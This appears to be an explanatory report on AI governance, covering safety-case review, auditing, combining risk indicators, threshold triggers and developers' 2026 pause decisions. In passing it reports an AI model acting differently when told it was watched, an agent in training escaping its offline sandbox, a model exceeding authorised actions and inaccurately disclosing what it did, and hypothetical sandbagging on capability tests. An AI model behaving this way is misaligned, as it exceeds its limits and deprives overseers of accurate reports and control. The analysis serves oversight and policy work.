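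Two reviewers should score each case independently before they discuss it. Discussion often improves a verdict, but it hides how much the reviewers disagreed at first. Independent lists of flaws can also be used to estimate how many flaws both reviewers missed. Suppose one reviewer finds ten flaws, the other finds eight, and four flaws are on both lists. If each reviewer was equally likely to notice every flaw, the case probably contains about 20 flaws (10 × 8 / 4). Together they found 14, so about six remain. The true number is likely to be higher, because both reviewers tend to spot the obvious flaws and miss the subtle ones.

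Reviewers also need the unredacted text. They could score the public and full versions separately, and readers could tell from the difference whether the hidden evidence makes the case stronger or weaker without learning what it is. Readers could not check the second score, so at least two separate organisations should have access to the full text.

A more ambitious proposal, *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), recommends that auditors with deep and secure access to private information verify developers' safety and security claims. They would examine the whole company, including its internal use of AI and how it makes safety decisions, not only the products it sells. The paper accompanied the launch of AVERI, a non-profit institute that a former OpenAI policy chief founded to promote independent audits.

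The proposal has four AI Assurance Levels, from a time-limited audit at level 1 to continuous checks at level 4 that should hold up even if a company tries to deceive the auditor. The later abstract of *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 as a baseline for frontier AI in general. The levels grade the audit rather than the safety case, so a terrible case could still receive a level 4 audit. But they would help readers judge how much weight a verdict deserves. METR's October and November reviews concern the same August report, yet one relied on the report alone and the other on extensive internal data, so their scores should not be listed in a single column as if they were equivalent. The main practical obstacle, which Fortune also raises, is finding enough qualified auditors.

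Language models could relieve that shortage. Anthropic's August report already includes Claude's review of the misalignment section. A model can read 186 pages in minutes and apply the same rubric to every case. The problem is that Claude is judging an argument about its own trustworthiness. Models from several developers would be better, although they may share blind spots because they were trained on similar data.

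Agreement between copies of the model would prove little, as with Barrett and colleagues' 50 copies of one model. A better test is to plant known errors in old safety cases, such as a circular argument or a miscopied score, and count how many the model finds. People could then use models to search for flaws but make the final judgment themselves.

### A minimal dataset

The sketch below shows what researchers could record for each case. The last column contains the entries for Anthropic's February 2026 section on automated research, in the revised form that METR expected after its first review.

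| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Which draft the reviewers scored | Expected revision, April 2026 |
| Systems | Which models the claim covers | Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker Anthropic models |
| Threat | What could go wrong | AI automates research in a dangerous field |
| Top-level claim | The exact claim, with a probability | Risk of catastrophe is "very low"; no probability |
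| Type of argument | Inability, control or trustworthiness | Inability |
| Critical evidence | What would change the conclusion if it were wrong | Survey of 16 staff |
| Access | What the reviewers saw, and the audit's assurance level | Report, private supplement and written answers; no level |
| Independence | Who paid, and who could block publication | No payment to METR; Anthropic held a veto |
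| First reviewer's score | How well the case's own evidence supports the claim | METR: significant issues |
| Second reviewer's score | The same judgement, made separately | Missing |
| Open objections | Number and severity | Four significant, three minor |
| Agreement with conclusion | The reviewers' view after using all evidence | METR: agrees |
| Later evidence | Errors or incidents that came to light afterwards | No credible reports of such automation by May 2026 |

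Researchers could fill in most of these fields today from METR's published reviews. The second score is missing for all five, so nobody can calculate inter-rater agreement. This would be one of the easiest gaps to close, because another organisation could score the public versions without anyone's permission.

The dataset would still grow slowly. If five developers each published three reports a year, with four threats in each, they would produce 60 cases annually. Two reviewers scoring every case would take about four years to reach the 250 needed to estimate kappa with reasonable precision.

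## How should indicators be combined and acted on?

Governments cannot wait years for a good set of safety case scores, so for now they have to act on several imperfect indicators. They need to work out how much information each indicator adds to the others and how to respond when one changes. They should also expect companies to behave differently once an indicator has consequences for them.

### Counting the same evidence twice

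Suppose an official puts the risk of some disaster at 2% and then sees two warning signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 3. If the signs are independent, the official multiplies the odds of 1 to 49 by 3 twice and gets 9 to 49, or about 15.5%. If the second sign only repeats the first, it adds no information, and the odds should be 3 to 49, or about 5.8%. Counting the repeat as new evidence would make the estimate about 2.7 times as high as it should be.

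Most pairs of indicators fall in between. The ratio for the second sign should be the one that applies once the first has appeared. If that ratio is 1.5 instead of 3, the estimate is 8.4%.

Two good indicators often give warnings together because both detect the same danger, so their agreement is no reason to discount either. The problem is shared error, so it helps to ask whether one mistake could have produced both warnings. For example, if METR's tasks turned out to be unlike real work, its time horizons would be misleading, and so would any forecast that relies on them. That mistake would not affect a report that an agent had broken into a company's servers.

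Public warnings can overlap too. Mother Jones quotes three prominent people who sounded far more alarmed in the autumn of 2026: Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, Paul Christiano, and Ajeya Cotra. Cotra is married to Christiano and works at METR, whose report on the pace of progress at Anthropic was the most influential new evidence behind the general alarm. Someone who has already taken that report into account should not count these three people's worry as three more pieces of evidence.

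### AND, OR and averages

An official with two alarms can respond only when both sound (AND) or when either does (OR). Suppose that each is like the earlier imaginary alarm, with 90% detection and 10% false alarms, and that their errors are independent. With the same 2% base rate, 1,000 situations would turn out as follows:

| Rule | Disasters caught | Disasters missed | False alarms | Chance of disaster after an alarm |
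|---|---|---|---|---|
| One alarm alone | 18 | 2 | 98 | 15.5% |
| Both must sound (AND) | 16.2 | 3.8 | 9.8 | 62.3% |
| Either is enough (OR) | 19.8 | 0.2 | 186.2 | 9.6% |

An AND rule, which requires every indicator to show a warning before anyone acts, makes sense when the response is expensive or hard to reverse, such as withdrawing a model that many businesses use. An OR rule, which requires only one warning, is better when the response is cheap, such as another week of testing, and when one of the indicators might miss a danger. For example, a model that hides its abilities will pass a capability test, and an AND rule would then prevent a response even if every other indicator showed a warning.

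Neither rule helps if the alarms are wrong in the same cases. Two copies of one alarm catch 18 disasters and give 98 false alarms whether the official waits for both or acts on either one.

The third option is to combine everything into a weighted index. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) gives Anthropic the best overall grade, but the overall grades don't show that OpenAI leads in risk assessment. The weights in an index also determine how much improvement in one area makes up for a decline in another.

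Adding indicator scores together assumes that each one contributes to risk regardless of the others. Suppose an analyst rates a model's capability and the weakness of its safeguards from 0 to 10 and averages the two ratings. A very capable model with perfect safeguards (10 and 0), a harmless model with no safeguards (0 and 10) and a fairly capable model with mediocre safeguards (5 and 5) all get a 5, although only the third is dangerous. If harm requires both a capable model and a failed safeguard, the analyst should multiply the ratings instead, which gives 0, 0 and 25. Anyone who publishes an index should also publish its components so that readers can combine them differently.

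### From an indicator to a trigger

An indicator becomes a trigger when somebody commits in advance to taking a particular action if it reaches a particular value. *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos et al., 2025), written at the non-profit SaferAI, sets out a scheme for doing this. SaferAI later graded companies' policies partly on whether they follow the scheme.

The developer starts with a risk tolerance, the most risk that it will accept, preferably as a probability of a certain amount of harm per year. Campos and colleagues think regulators should set this figure, as they do in aviation, where the American standard allows less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. The developer then works out step by step how its model could cause the harm, and chooses two kinds of measurement:

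- **Key risk indicators (KRIs)** measure the danger. Most are test scores, but they can also come from outside the company, such as a rise in criminals' use of language models.
- **Key control indicators (KCIs)** measure how well the safeguards work, for example how many times a month users get past them.

Each key risk indicator (KRI) threshold is paired with a key control indicator (KCI) threshold. If the model crosses the KRI threshold, the safeguards must meet the KCI threshold. If they do not, the developer has to stop development until they do.

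Campos and colleagues give a fictional example in which a developer must protect a model at "security level 3", on a scale of how hard a model is to steal, if it solves 24 (60%) of the 40 professional-level hacking exercises in Cybench. The aim is to keep the chance of $500 million in economic damage below 1% a year.

They don't show how they calculated the pair, but they might have reasoned as follows. Suppose that theft is the only route to the damage, and that thieves who had the model would have a 10% chance of causing it. To keep the risk of damage below 1% a year, security has to keep the chance of theft below 10% a year. If the next model gives thieves a 40% chance, the limit on theft falls to 2.5%. Any two of the risk tolerance, the capability and the controls determine the third. In practice, as Campos and colleagues point out, developers have few safeguards against the worst risks,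 so capability is often the only one of the three they can adjust.

To decide where the 60% should be, they suggest surveying experts on which hacking tasks a model must master before it raises a criminal group's chance of getting malware into a large American company by ten percentage points. A test made of those tasks would have a real-world meaning that most benchmarks lack.

Pairing indicators removes some of their ambiguity. A higher hacking score is much more worrying if security has stayed the same than if it has improved to match. But Campos and colleagues admit that it is still hard to quantify how capabilities translate into risks. A pair also stops being useful when models saturate its test, as Claude Opus 4.6 did with Anthropic's cyber evaluations.

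*Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) argues that capability thresholds are the wrong tool for now because the science of risk assessment is too weak to avoid contested judgement calls. The AI Futures Project, for which Lifland writes, would rather cap the computing power that companies use for AI research. A cap is easier to enforce because nobody has to agree on what a model can do, but this also means the cap doesn't change when a model turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

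### Where developers draw their lines

xAI has published some of the most precise limits. xAI's *RMF Draft* (2025), from February of that year, left the thresholds for a later version. In August, xAI (2025) set two conditions for releasing a model. It had to answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and it had to be dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a public test that compares a model's answers under pressure to lie with its answers to neutral questions.

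A precise limit can still be weak. A model that lied 49% of the time would have passed. The online critique *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* also objects that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic misalignment. The limit on restricted questions is stricter but might not stop a patient attacker. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of getting an answer, someone who tried 20 versions would have a 64% chance of getting at least one.

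The version that took effect on 30 June (xAI, 2026) includes neither number in its criteria for accepting risk. xAI now reviews a model's risk tier, adds a safety margin and makes an overall judgement on the evidence. It explains only in general terms that it may change its approach as it learns more. The new version takes many of its terms from the EU's Code of Practice, so xAI may have rewritten it with regulators in mind. It covers more dangers than the old one, including large-scale manipulation. But outsiders can't easily show that xAI's judgement is wrong, whereas they could have shown that a model failed the MASK limit.

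Other developers use early-warning thresholds, or "yellow lines", set below the dangerous level to leave time to prepare. Google DeepMind (2025) runs early-warning evaluations and applies safeguards before a model reaches a "critical capability level". In April 2026 it added lower "tracked capability levels" in some areas to spot less extreme risks sooner.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) describes a "leading indicators assessment" with a different purpose: ruling out dangerous scenarios early. For example, if a model can't get past a technical bottleneck in making a weapon, Microsoft can set that scenario aside. A missed warning is especially harmful in this kind of screening because it may end the inquiry, so the threshold for investigating further should be low.

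The gap between the yellow line and the red one should depend on how fast capability grows and how often the company tests. Suppose a company considers a time horizon of 40 hours dangerous and tests its models every six months. At METR's rate of one doubling every 129 days, the horizon grows about 2.7-fold between tests, so the yellow line can be no higher than 15 hours. If the safeguards take another three months to build, the limit drops to about 9 hours. xAI promises a full risk assessment only once a year, with smaller ones when circumstances change. At METR's rate, a company that relied only on an annual assessment would need a yellow line at about a seventh of the dangerous level.

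### When a measure starts to matter

Goodhart's law holds that a measure tends to become less reliable once people use it as a target, because they find ways to improve the number without improving what it measures. If xAI had trained its models on questions like those in MASK, for example, their scores would probably have improved whether or not the models became more honest elsewhere. The Safetywashing study found a subtler version of this problem, in which a company can raise many safety scores just by making its model more capable.

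Models can also distort the measurements. *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (Rodriguez, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when testers told it someone was reading. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. Under SaferAI's scheme, a developer that can't measure its controls hasn't met the key control indicator (KCI) threshold and should wait.

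OpenAI has since proposed a measure that may be harder for a model to fake. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #197* reports that the company published the perplexity of its base models over time and suggested using it to help pace AI development. Perplexity measures how poorly a model predicts text, so lower is better. But it has no direct connection to any particular harm, and it depends on which text the company uses. Training a base model is also only the first stage of building a finished one, so a company under a perplexity limit could shift effort to later stages.

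Companies can also change the rule instead of the score. In 2025 OpenAI added a clause to its safety framework that lets it relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without similar safeguards. Rodriguez attributes this to competition, in which a company that holds back loses customers, investors and researchers to its rivals. The clause makes commercial sense, but if every developer had one, a single careless release could lead them all to relax their requirements at once.

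Anthropic is one of the four companies that weakened earlier promises to pause, and its chief executive still opposes a halt. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that its benefits are great and that companies can build it safely. He says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise, but he does not give a measurement that would lead it to that conclusion.

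Not every revision weakens a company's rules. Google DeepMind's change in April added a threshold, and Anthropic's new threshold for automated research addressed one of METR's objections to the old one. Readers could more easily tell a correction from a weakening if they knew whether the company's newest model would have failed the old rule. Companies should therefore report results under both the old and new rules for at least one release after any change.

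### What prompted the decisions of 2026

Developers held back several times in 2026, and the reasons varied:

| Decision | What prompted it |
|---|---|
| OpenAI pauses its largest training run for a few weeks | Capability: Astra was extremely good at hacking |
| OpenAI halts training and tool use by its most powerful models, September | Incident: an agent in training got onto the internet |
| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra, September | Alignment tests: the model did worse than its predecessor |
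| Anthropic delays pretraining its next model from November to January | No specific indicator made public |

Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* describes the September incident, in which an agent that was supposed to work offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the training run continued for about two and a half hours. A trigger should therefore include a deadline for the response.

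Eight days later OpenAI shelved a different model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The company confirmed that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). Rai (2026) writes in *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* that it tended to go beyond what users had authorised without checking back, and that in some tests it did not accurately disclose what it had done. It had also become less likely to give up on hard tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that persistence against the risk of unauthorised actions.

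This is the clearest recent case of an alignment measure stopping a release, but outsiders can't learn much from it about where OpenAI's threshold is. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said the model had done worse than its predecessor in two safety evaluations. Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* notes that the original report did not name the evaluations. If the rule is that a new model must behave at least as well as the last one, it may be too weak, because a more capable model can do more damage each time it misbehaves.

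Anthropic's delay is different because, according to its CEO, Dario Amodei, neither a security incident nor a credible concern about one prompted it. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company put off pretraining by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model's weights (the files someone would need to steal to copy it) and to improve its alignment. Amodei said Anthropic would extend the delay if necessary.

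Indicators influenced Amodei's general view that AI development should slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) had argued in September that AI was advancing much faster than before. The Indian Express's *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* gives the Hugging Face break-in as the other main reason. But neither reason explains why the delay should be six weeks rather than two or twenty.

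METR's report on the pace of research at Anthropic cannot have been the public trigger either. It appeared on 5 November, after Anthropic had disclosed a delay of "more than a month" in a share filing on 26 October, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. *Same Song, New Ticker* also complains that nobody outside the company saw the original start date or can check the new one, but accepts that something probably did move, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

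The six-week delay may have little effect on when dangerous AI arrives. In the AI Futures Project's model, the median postponement is only two to three days because other research continues in the meantime. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The group expects a larger effect from another of Anthropic's commitments, an experimental 14-day wait before it uses each new frontier model for capabilities research. If Anthropic kept this up throughout a period of rapid AI progress, the waits would postpone the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all office work by about four.

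These figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they come from a group that expects AI to accelerate its own development. They also measure only lost time. If six weeks of security work prevents the theft of a dangerous model, the delay is worth far more than three days.

### False alarms and missed ones

How strong the evidence must be before somebody acts depends on what each kind of mistake costs. Let F be the cost of acting when no disaster was coming, and M the loss that timely action would prevent. Acting is worthwhile if the probability of disaster, P, is high enough:

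P > F / (F + M)

If M is ten times F, the threshold is 1 in 11, or 9.1%. The official with two independent warning signs has an estimate of 15.5% and should act. An official whose second sign repeated the first has an estimate of 5.8% and should not, so counting the same evidence twice can reverse the decision. If the action would prevent only half the loss, the threshold rises to 16.7%, and neither official should act.

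The relative harm of missed disasters and false alarms also determines whether to use the AND rule or the OR rule. With the alarms in the earlier table, the OR rule catches 3.6 more disasters in every 1,000 situations than the AND rule but gives 176.4 more false alarms, so it is better if a missed disaster is more than 49 times as harmful as a false alarm.

A false alarm can reduce safety as well as lose money. If a careful developer pauses and a careless one takes the lead, the pause may increase the risk it was meant to reduce. So although extinction is far worse than a delayed product, that may not justify stopping at almost any warning. Amodei worries that a pause would let authoritarian states take the lead. Lifland agrees that the American lead over China is too short for a long slowdown by the United States alone, but concludes that governments should pause AI research as soon as possible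 and use the time to negotiate an international deal. The two disagree more about whether such a deal is achievable than about the size of F and M.

Delay also has a commercial cost. Tech Trenches quotes Amodei as saying that holding back Mythos from February to June probably lost Anthropic "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". The public may also lose out if slower progress delays new medicines. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, therefore recommend that the United States prepare now for a possible slowdown, with policies that would do little harm if the risks turn out to be exaggerated.

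Developers can apply the same principle to their own triggers by matching the response to the strength of the evidence. If an extra week of testing costs a thousandth of the loss it could prevent, it is worthwhile when the chance of preventing that loss is about 0.1% or higher, so a single yellow line could trigger it. Withdrawing a model should require stronger evidence, ideally from indicators that don't share the same errors.
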